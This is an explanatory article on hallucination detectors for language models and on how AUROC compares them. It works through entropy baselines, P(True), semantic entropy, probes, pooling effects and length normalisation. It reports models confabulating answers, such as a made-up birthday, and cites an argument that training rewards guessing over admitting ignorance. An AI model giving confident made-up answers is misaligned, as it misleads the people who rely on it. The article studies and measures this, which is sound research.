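# Comparing hallucination detectors by AUROC: entropy baselines, P(True) and what the scores show

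## Hallucination detectors and how they are tested

A hallucination detector scores answers from a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) by how likely they are to be wrong. An application can use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, warn the user, or look the matter up before replying. Researchers have proposed many detectors and mostly compare them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

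### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is factually wrong or unsupported, whatever the cause. This definition is loose, but the field has no tighter one that everybody accepts. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) criticizes this lack of agreement and proposes also counting statements that are incoherent or that a human expert cannot verify. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid the word because its meaning varies between areas, and call the same task "error detection".

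Some hallucinations are stable. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, notes that a model may pick up the false but much-discussed claim that vaccines cause autism if its training text repeats the claim often enough. Such a model might well give the same false answer all ten times if asked the question ten times.

Others change from one attempt to the next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers confabulations, meaning that they are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary answers change with irrelevant details such as the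 random seed (the number that starts the computer's random-number generator). A blog post of the same title by their Oxford research group, OATML, gives a simple test, which is to ask the question again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes. The birthday answer does change, but the vaccine claim, once learned, probably would not.

The Oxford group wanted the narrower term because it saw no reason to expect one mechanism behind every kind of wrong answer. The term excludes misconceptions learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that training happened to reward. The distinction matters for detectors because several of the best-known ones look for answers that change.

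Kalai and colleagues argue that models make up a birthday instead of saying "I don't know" because of how developers train and grade them. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Birthdays are also hard to learn because no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

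### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever part of the answer already exists. The software then picks one token, appends it, and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

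P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The software can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Many detectors use "sampled answers", which are several answers sampled from the same model for the same question.

Temperature controls how random the sampling of each token is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the tokens that were already more likely. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D. Suppose (the numbers are invented)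 that the model gives the final letter C a probability of 60% and D 40%. At temperature 1, four in ten sampled answers name the wrong target. At 0.5 about three in ten do, and at 0.1 fewer than two in a hundred. A reader who asked ten times at the lowest setting would probably never see D, even though the model itself still gives it a probability of 40%.

For this reason, tests commonly use two temperature settings. Farquhar and colleagues graded one answer drawn at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt. They then drew ten more at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied. The details differ between groups. Tan and colleagues, for example, graded a greedy answer and drew their samples at 0.5, where answers vary less than at 1.

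### What access each kind of detector needs

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors through the same procedure, sorts them by how much access to the model each one needs.

Black-box detectors need only the text a model produces. Some prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating and use that as the score. Others sample several answers and measure how much they disagree. Both methods work on commercial models that customers can query but whose internals they cannot inspect.

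Gray-box detectors also need the token probabilities. Perplexity scores a single answer from the average log-probability of its tokens. P(True) asks the model in a second prompt whether a proposed answer is correct, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Semantic entropy, the Oxford method, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread across the groups.

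White-box detectors use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce the next token. They usually rely on a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from answers they have already marked right or wrong. People can run a probe only if they have a copy of the model or their supplier exposes its internals.

A detector's access level depends partly on how someone implements it. Semantic entropy and P(True) are gray-box methods, but when Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI did not yet release the model's token probabilities, so they estimated both scores from text alone. For semantic entropy, they counted how many sampled answers fell into each group. For P(True), they asked the yes-or-no question ten times and used the share of yes answers as the score.

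### One question through the test

In their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat what the STARD10 protein does. The model answered that it holds back the mTOR pathway by inhibiting two protein complexes. The dataset's reference answer is that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein.

Next comes the labeller, which in this experiment was GPT-4. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had to reply yes or no: does the proposed answer mean the same as the expected one? Here it does not, so the correct label is "wrong". (Other studies label by counting shared words, or have people do it.)

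The detector then scores the same answer. It may query the model again, but it has no access to the reference answer or the label. Semantic entropy uses the sampled answers. In one, the protein regulates the cell's actin skeleton; in another, it suppresses genetic recombination; in the third, it breaks down fats in the liver. Because the three answers have three different meanings, the score is high, as it should be for a wrong answer. The third sample was close to the right subject, but this doesn't affect the label, which applies only to the mTOR answer. A different detector would have scored that answer from other evidence, such as its token probabilities.

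One success proves little, because a detector that gave every answer a high score would have done just as well on stard10. The researchers repeated the procedure with six models on 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which makes 30 combinations of model and dataset. Each combination yields a score and a label for every answer, and the AUROC summarises how well the scores separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Detectors that learn from examples, such as probes, got a further 400 questions per dataset for training.

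Tests usually exclude refusals. Tan and colleagues had their labeller mark each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and discarded the last group. Li and colleagues also exclude abstentions. Tests normally treat a whole short answer as a single unit. Longer text takes more work to test. Farquhar and colleagues had to break biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and check each by hand (45 were false).

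The same few question sets turn up in study after study:

- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions.
- NQ-Open collects real queries to Google Search that one can answer without a source text.
- SQuAD is a reading-comprehension set with questions about passages from Wikipedia; its second version adds questions that the passage does not answer.
- CoQA puts its questions in the course of a conversation.
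- BioASQ draws on an annual challenge in life-science question answering.

Evaluations that use SQuAD can give models different tasks. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages because models that could see them made too few mistakes for a study of confabulation, so the models had to answer from memory. Li and colleagues use the second version of SQuAD to test whether models can extract answers from evidence. A detector's AUROC on one task may be quite different from its AUROC on the other.

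### A model's hallucination rate is a different number

News about hallucination is mostly about models, not detectors. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience and reports a hallucination rate for each model, defined as wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions together. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This means that when Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about six times in ten and abstained the rest of the time. The rate leaves out correct answers, so it does not mean that 59% of all Astra's answers were false. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, got more questions right on the same benchmark.

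The hallucination rate can also differ greatly from the share of wrong answers among those a detector has to judge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 39% and 81% for GPT-5. Out of every hundred questions, Haiku attempted about 38 and got roughly 22 wrong, while GPT-5 attempted about 88 and got roughly 49 wrong. The share of wrong answers among those given (the base rate) is therefore 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5, so a detector test that discards refusals would include almost the same mix of right and wrong answers from either model.

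Neither number measures how well a detector separates right answers from wrong ones. Errors can be easy to detect even in a model that guesses constantly, if its wrong answers vary when a question is repeated and its right ones stay the same. A model that rarely errs can be harder to check if it gives the same wrong answer every time. AUROC measures how well a detector works on a particular model's answers to a particular set of questions.

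### From a higher AUROC to a better detector

Papers on hallucination detection often include a table in which one method has the highest AUROC. Concluding from the table that this method is the better detector requires six premises that the table does not supply.

1. The labels are right. AUROC compares scores with labels, so when a labeller marks a true answer wrong, a detector that rightly gave it a low score loses credit.
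2. The labelling errors do not favour one detector. Mistakes that fall at random pull every detector towards 0.5. But if the labeller tends to fail long answers, a detector whose scores rise with length gets credit for agreeing with the mistake.
3. The errors counted are the kind the detector claims to find. Semantic entropy targets confabulations, yet the Oxford test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors learned from training data. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.
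4. The researchers ran the baselines, the older methods in the comparison, at full strength. P(True) was a single bare question in Tan and colleagues' study. In the Oxford one it was a long prompt with sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. Beating the first is no guarantee of beating the second.
5. The result carries over to other data and models. Li and colleagues built their benchmark because published studies differ in their models, prompts and sampling settings, and most cover only a narrow range of tasks.
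6. A better ranking means better decisions. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while an application has to choose a cut-off and live with the wrong answers that get through and the right ones it blocks.

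## What AUROC measures

An application usually acts on a detector's scores by picking a threshold and flagging every answer that scores at or above it. A "positive" here is a wrong answer, so the true-positive rate (also called sensitivity) is the share of wrong answers that get flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of right answers that get flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but usually flags more right ones too. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

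### Drawing the curve

Take seven answers, four right and three wrong. Suppose that a detector gives the right ones scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the wrong ones 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold above 0.9 flags nothing. As the threshold drops past each score, one more answer joins the flagged group:

| Threshold | Answer added | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
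| 0.9 | wrong | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | right | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | wrong | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | right | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 2/4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | right | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | right | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. With so few answers, it is a staircase that rises by a third for each wrong answer and moves right by a quarter for each correct one. A perfect detector's curve would reach the top before moving right, while random scores would keep the curve close to the diagonal.

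The area under this staircase is made up of four columns, each a quarter wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The area is therefore ¼ × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. Since the columns are equally wide, 0.75 is also their average height. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) describes the area more generally as the average sensitivity when every false-positive rate counts equally. That includes rates nobody would accept, such as flagging 90% of the right answers.

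### The same number from pairs

Counting pairs of one wrong and one right answer also gives 0.75, without a curve. Three wrong answers and four right ones make 12 pairs, and a pair is in order if the wrong answer has the higher score. The wrong answer at 0.3 outscores two right answers, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.9 outscores all four. Nine of the 12 pairs are in order, and 9/12 is 0.75.

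The two results agree because each column under the staircase corresponds to one right answer, and its height is the share of wrong answers that scored higher. The first column, for the right answer at 0.7, is a third high because only one of the three wrong answers scored higher, at 0.9. Each pair in which the wrong answer scored higher therefore adds a twelfth to the area, and pairs in the opposite order add nothing.

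Statisticians know this pair count as the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, an older test of whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the link to radiologists with an example. One reader had rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The scans came from 58 healthy patients and 51 who were not healthy, which makes 2,958 pairs. The reader's ratings earned 2,642 points out of 2,958, or 0.893, which is exactly the area under the curve when its points are joined by straight lines. The reader had rated each scan separately, and the calculation uses those ratings to work out how often the reader would have picked the abnormal scan from a random pair. It doesn't assume that the ratings follow a bell curve or any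 other particular distribution.

On a five-point scale many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half a point. If the wrong answer at 0.6 had scored 0.7, the same as one of the right answers, the count would rise from 9 to 9.5 and the AUROC to 0.79. The same threshold would flag both answers, so the curve would run diagonally at that point, and the area under the diagonal accounts for the half point. Some hallucination detectors produce many ties. For example, the Oxford group estimated P(True) for GPT-4 from ten yes-or-no replies, so the score could take only eleven values. A detector that gave every answer the same score would tie on every pair and get an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

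*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Ties aside, detectors in that range put 15 to 30 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order.

### What leaves the number unchanged

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the seven scores with their ranks, from 1 for the lowest to 7 for the highest, leaves the same nine pairs in order. Squaring the scores, taking their logarithms or multiplying them by a hundred doesn't change the AUROC either. Entropy therefore gives the same AUROC whether it is measured in bits or in nats, two units that differ by a constant factor.

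Rescaling the scores can change AUROC if it doesn't treat every answer alike. For example, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can move a long answer past a short one in the ranking. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, this kind of adjustment made a large difference to an entropy score on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are a word or a short phrase.

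AUROC can also stay the same when the base rate changes. Suppose the test set contained ten copies of each right answer in the example, making 40 right answers and three wrong ones. The base rate falls from 43% to 7%, but 90 of the 120 pairs are in order, so the AUROC is still 0.75. (At a threshold of 0.6, though, the share of flagged answers that are wrong drops from two in three to one in six.) This property lets researchers compare a detector's results on a weak model and a strong one without the score changing merely because one model errs more often.

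AUROC is unaffected by a change in base rate only while the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each keep the same distribution. Copying answers guarantees this, but real changes in base rate seldom do. If the test set instead gained four right answers to very easy questions, each scoring 0.05, the detector would rank all 12 new pairs correctly. The AUROC would rise to 21/24, or 0.875, even though the scores of the original seven answers had not changed.

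### Why researchers chose it for entropies

These properties suit entropy scores, because an entropy isn't a probability. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers Paris with a probability of 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. Entropy can exceed 1, as it does with four equally likely answers (1.39 nats), so 0.94 doesn't mean a 94% chance of error. Entropies don't have to be converted to probabilities to calculate AUROC, which is high when wrong answers tend to have higher entropies than right ones.

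The main alternative to AUROC at the time was the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a system gave that each answer was right and the actual result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a system that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues argue that this does not work for free-form text. A language model gives a probability to a particular string of tokens, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are all the same right answer. Computing a Brier score would require the total probability of every way to say it, and nobody can list them all. They argue that entropy is easier because it is an average over the model's own answers, so it can be estimated from a sample of them.

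Their argument is sound for a single answer's raw probability, but weaker for methods that group sampled answers by meaning. If seven of ten sampled answers mean "Paris", then 0.7 is a rough estimate of the total probability of that meaning, and a Brier score can be computed from it. P(True) avoids the problem because its score is already a probability that the answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that proposed P(True), used AUROC to measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score to measure both that and calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure.

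Kuhn and colleagues also misstate the definition. They describe AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher uncertainty score than an incorrect one, which is backwards. By that definition, the seven-answer example would score 0.25 and a perfect detector would score 0. The mistake seems confined to the wording. They report an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where ten sampled answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Since uncertainty was higher when the model was wrong, 0.83 only makes sense if they calculated AUROC the usual way.

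AUROC depends on whether a high score means an error or a correct answer, so this direction is worth checking in any comparison. P(True) is high for answers the model rates as likely to be correct, so researchers must reverse it before using it as an error score. Reversing any score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. If researchers picked the direction after seeing the labels, no detector could fall below 0.5, and useless ones would often land slightly above it by chance. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), which examines 35 uncertainty scores on four datasets, rules this out by keeping each score's originally published direction.

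### Mixing easy and hard questions

AUROC can be badly misleading when researchers pool questions from several datasets. Kuhn and colleagues' largest model answered 50.6% of TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of CoQA questions correctly. With those rates rounded to 50% and 80%, a test with 100 questions from each dataset would have 50 wrong and 50 right answers from TriviaQA, and 20 wrong and 80 right from CoQA.

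Now imagine a detector that can't tell right from wrong within either dataset, with an AUROC of 0.5 on both, but happens to give every TriviaQA answer a higher score than every CoQA answer. The pooled test has 70 wrong and 130 right answers, which make 9,100 pairs:

- 4,100 pairs come from a single dataset, and the detector earns half of them, or 2,050.
- 4,000 pairs set a wrong TriviaQA answer against a right CoQA answer. All are in order.
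- 1,000 pairs set a wrong CoQA answer against a right TriviaQA answer. None is in order.

That makes 6,050 out of 9,100, or an AUROC of 0.66. All the detector has done is to recognise which dataset is harder.

Pooling can also lower a good detector's AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 on each dataset, but all its scores for CoQA are higher than its scores for TriviaQA. It ranks 3,280 of the 4,100 within-dataset pairs correctly, but none of the 4,000 cross-dataset pairs in one direction and all 1,000 in the other. Its pooled AUROC is therefore 0.47, lower than the useless detector's.

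*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of this reversal and likens it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The paper averages the AUROCs of its separate test sets instead. The Oxford group's main AUROC for semantic entropy, 0.79, is also an average, taken over its 30 combinations of model and dataset.

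Even within one dataset, the ranking of detectors can depend on how AUROC is calculated. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested detectors by cross-validation, which divides the questions into parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn. On its long-text dataset, a detector called Gated Hybrid came first with 0.731 when the AUROCs of the folds were averaged. When a single AUROC was calculated from all the folds together, Gated Hybrid fell to 0.688 and another detector, CoCoA SP, led with 0.728. A plausible reason is that a detector refitted for each fold may put its scores on a slightly different scale each time. The dataset had only 30 questions, so either lead could also be due to chance.

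Averaging, however, ignores every comparison between answers from different datasets. An application that sends trivia and reading-comprehension questions through the same detector, with one threshold, needs scores that mean the same thing for both. The good detector in the example would work poorly there, and the pooled AUROC of 0.47 would be a fair indication of that if the test had roughly the application's mix of questions. If each dataset had its own threshold, the average would be the better guide.

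### Judging the question or the answer

The same problem exists within a single dataset, since some questions are harder than others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each and gets nine answers right on the first question and one on the second. Every answer to the first question has a certainty of 1, and every answer to the second has a certainty of 0. (High certainty should go with right answers here, so the direction is reversed.) Over all twenty answers, the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because all the scores tie.

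Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the point in a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so λ is 0.18. Most tests of hallucination detectors grade one answer per question, which makes λ zero. The AUROC is then based only on comparisons between different questions, so even a high AUROC cannot by itself establish that the detector detected anything about the answer beyond the difficulty of the question.

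A detector can reach a high AUROC from problem difficulty alone. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written to maths problems, and predicted whether each was right from how the model did in its other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, only one other attempt was used. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the solution. Published AUROCs for probes that read a model's activations while it reasons range from 0.79 to 0.95.

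Bulut then rebuilt one such probe, which tries to predict success from the activations after only four tokens of reasoning. It reached an AUROC of 0.849 on a pooled test of 1,024 attempts. When it compared attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, no better than chance, across the 22 problems on which the model had both succeeded and failed often enough to allow a comparison. A probe can therefore reach a pooled AUROC of 0.85 without being able to tell successful from failed attempts at the same problem. The result does not show that probes in general detect only difficulty, because the test used maths problems and an unusually early probe.

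Some hallucination detectors give each question a single score by design. Semantic entropy, for example, stays the same whichever answer the labeller grades. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that any such method has an AUROC of exactly 50% among answers to the same question. The paper also reports results for three detectors that score each answer separately. On TyDiQA-GP, their pooled and within-question AUROCs were close, but on TruthfulQA one of them, HARP, had a noticeably lower AUROC within questions.

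How much this matters depends on the application. A detector that only identifies which questions a model tends to get wrong is useful for deciding which answers to withhold when there is one answer per question, and a test that compares answers to different questions is appropriate for that use. The same detector can't help choose the best of ten answers to one question. Zhou and colleagues tested four certainty scores on five models with maths and science questions. Every score was better at identifying the questions a model would probably get right than at identifying the right answers to a given question. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance at the second task.

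### Equal areas, different curves

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still make very different mistakes. Go back to the four right and three wrong answers, and consider two new detectors, B and C. From the highest score to the lowest, they rank the answers like this:

- Detector B: wrong, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right.
- Detector C: right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right.

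For B, two wrong answers outscore all four right ones and the third outscores one, which makes nine pairs. For C, each wrong answer outscores three right ones, which also makes nine. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 9/12, or 0.75, but their curves cross. B catches two of the three wrong answers with no false alarms, but flags three of the four right answers before it catches the third. C flags one right answer first, then catches all three wrong answers with no further false alarms.

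The better choice between B and C depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the penalty is 1 for blocking a right answer and 3 for letting a wrong one through, as it might be in a medical application. At its best threshold, B then has a total penalty of 3, from either one missed error or three blocked right answers, while C's total is 1. If the penalty for letting a wrong answer through is only 0.5, B's lowest total is 0.5 and C's is 1.

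Hand points out that a detector with a smaller area under the curve can still be the better one at nearly every threshold that anyone would use. This can happen when ROC curves cross, which he expects to be common because researchers tend to compare methods that perform about equally well, and similar curves are unlikely to stay apart along their whole length. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared classifiers on ten datasets and found one with the best curve throughout on only one of the ten. Much the same applies to hallucination detectors whose AUROCs differ by a point or two.

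### Does AUROC compare detectors by the same standard?

Hand's main objection goes deeper than crossing curves. If an application knows the relative cost of its two mistakes, it can work out the threshold with the lowest total cost. If it doesn't know, it can average the lowest cost over a range of possible cost ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, with the weights taken from the detector's own scores. In his derivation, the average cost is

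2 × (share of right answers) × (share of wrong answers) × (1 − AUROC)

Detectors spread their scores differently, so AUROC weights missed errors and false alarms differently for each one. One detector's AUROC might give most of the weight to cases where missed errors are more serious, and another's to cases where false alarms are. But how serious each mistake is depends on the application, not the detector. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the bare numbers. His replacement, the H measure, gives every detector the same weights, which peak where the two mistakes are equally serious. Unlike AUROC, it changes with the base rate, as a measure of total loss must.

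Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that this criticism does not apply to the pairwise reading, because the probability that a wrong answer outscores a right one means the same thing for every detector. They also defend AUROC as a measure of cost. They argue that Hand's weights depend on the detector because he assumes that users always find the best threshold, which real users often fail to do. If instead all cost ratios are equally likely and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen answer, expected cost falls linearly as AUROC rises, by the same rule for every detector.

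Flach and colleagues make the measure consistent, but they do so with the odd assumption that a randomly chosen answer sets the threshold. Under that assumption, even a perfect detector will often have a bad threshold. Its expected loss is 1/4, and the worst possible detector's is 3/4, on a scale that gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight on average. No sensible developer would choose a threshold that way. The pairwise reading is safer, and it supports claims about how well a detector ranks answers. Which detector would have the lower expected loss in a particular application is a separate question. Developers who know even roughly how serious each kind of mistake is can answer it more directly by comparing the detectors at the thresholds they would actually use.

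## Entropy and likelihood baselines

The simplest detectors use only the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. They are based on the idea that a model puts most of its probability on one answer if it has learned a fact, and spreads it over several if it hasn't. Papers use "entropy baseline" for many such scores. Some need a single answer and others need ten or more, so it helps to know which one a new detector has beaten.

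### Five scores for one question

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch* (it was George Eliot). The model's first token is "George" with a probability of 0.5, "Eliot" with 0.25 or "Jane" with 0.25. After "George" comes "Eliot" (0.8) or "Orwell" (0.2), and after "Jane" always "Austen". The numbers are invented, each name counts as one token, and logarithms are natural. The model then has four possible answers:

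| Answer | Tokens | Probability | −log probability | Same, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | 2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Eliot | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Jane Austen | 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| George Orwell | 2 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.15 |

Greedy decoding produces "George Eliot", and three of the scores need only that answer. Sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Detectors use the negative logarithm, so that a higher score means a less likely answer:

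−log P(answer) = −(log 0.5 + log 0.8) = 0.92

Perplexity averages over the answer's N tokens before undoing the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token)) = exp(0.92 / 2) = 1.58

Leaving out the final exponential doesn't change the order of the scores, so perplexity and "average token loss" always have the same AUROC.

Mean token entropy also depends on the probabilities of tokens the model did not generate. At each step, the entropy is −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary. Here it is 1.04 for the first token and 0.50 for the second, which gives a mean of 0.77.

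The remaining two scores need many answers. Answer entropy is the average of −log P(answer) over everything the model might reply, weighted by probability:

answer entropy = −Σ P(answer) × log P(answer) = 1.29

For a real model, researchers estimate this from M sampled answers:

answer entropy ≈ −(1/M) × Σ log P(sampled answer)

If five samples contain "George Eliot" twice and each of the other answers once, the estimate is 1.38. If a third "George Eliot" replaces "George Orwell", the estimate is 1.10. Five samples don't include "George Orwell" 59% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues point out that improbable answers dominate this average because their logarithms are large, which makes the average hard to estimate from a small sample.

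Length-normalised entropy divides each sampled answer's log-probability by its number of tokens before averaging. The first set of five samples gives (0.46 + 0.46 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.15) / 5 = 0.83.

Detector names can be misleading. Kuhn and colleagues use "length-normalised entropy" for a score computed over many samples, while *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a score that needs one answer. In the latter paper's detailed results for two models, this score has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on all eight datasets, which suggests that the two are the same detector.

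### When one answer has several wordings

"George Eliot" and "Eliot" are the same answer, with a combined probability of 0.65. Counting them as one would lower the entropy from 1.29 to 0.86, so a third of the model's apparent uncertainty is only about wording. Semantic entropy removes this part by grouping answers by meaning. Single-answer scores have the same problem, since the 0.40 for "George Eliot" understates the answer's total probability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes this sensitivity to phrasing as the trade-off for using token-level scores, which take little compute.

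How much varied wording harms a detector depends on the task. If wording added the same amount to every question's entropy, the scores would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. The harm comes from questions whose right answers can be phrased in unusually many ways. It seems to be modest for short answers. With the largest model Kuhn and colleagues tested, length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

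Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that computer code is a much harder case. They tested both kinds of score on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For the single-answer score, they averaged the token loss of each model's answer at temperature 0. On TriviaQA, right answers tended to have a lower loss than wrong ones. The loss was also somewhat informative on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions and automatic tests check them.

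For the other kind, they drew 200 answers per question at temperature 1 and estimated the answer entropy. They hypothesized that answers vary when a model makes them up but not when it knows them. On TriviaQA, the largest model did have lower entropy on the questions it got right. On HumanEval, though, the AUROC of answer entropy fell as the models got bigger. Larger models solved harder problems, but they also often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem, which raised the entropy. Having too few samples is very unlikely to explain the decline, since there were 200 per question. The AUROC of a related score, the average loss over 30 sampled answers placed in one prompt, fell in the same way.

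Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is "not a robust measure" of whether a model knows an answer, especially as models get larger. Their evidence is strongest for tasks like programming, where one problem has many good solutions, and applies less to trivia, where a right answer is usually a name or a date.

### Long answers and length normalisation

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a loss of 0.1, a ten-token answer has a total loss of 1 and a hundred-token answer has a total loss of 10, even though the model assigned every token the same probability. Length normalisation is meant to correct for this.

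Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They think this is sometimes roughly true. On TriviaQA, however, the reference answers are very short, so a longer answer may well be more uncertain, and dividing by length would hide this. Normalising had no effect on the AUROC on TriviaQA, unlike on CoQA, because TriviaQA answers vary little in length. Kuhn and colleagues add that length normalisation has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification so far.

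Normalisation can also overcorrect for length. Suppose the model had replied "The novel was written by George Eliot", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the five extra words and the same probabilities as before for the name. The sequence probability would barely change, from 0.40 to 0.38, but the average loss per token would fall from 0.46 to 0.14, even though the model would be just as uncertain about the author.

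In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) say this dilution is why normalising hurt their single-answer score. They tested six models on three question sets, in 18 settings that differed by model, answer length and labelling method. Dividing by length lowered the average AUROC in all 18. The loss was at most 0.015 for short phrases but often far larger for full sentences, where two models fell from 0.65 to 0.53, close to chance.

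Surprisingly, the same division slightly raised the mean AUROC of their many-sample score, answer entropy, from 0.677 to 0.689. It may help by limiting the influence of long, improbable samples, which otherwise dominate the average.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores change with output length when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B translates, summarises or solves school maths problems. Longer outputs looked less certain when scored by sequence probability, but more certain when scored by perplexity or mean token entropy. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so for translation both trends were faults in the scores. The researchers correct for length by fitting a straight line to the scores plotted against length and using each output's distance from the line as its new score.

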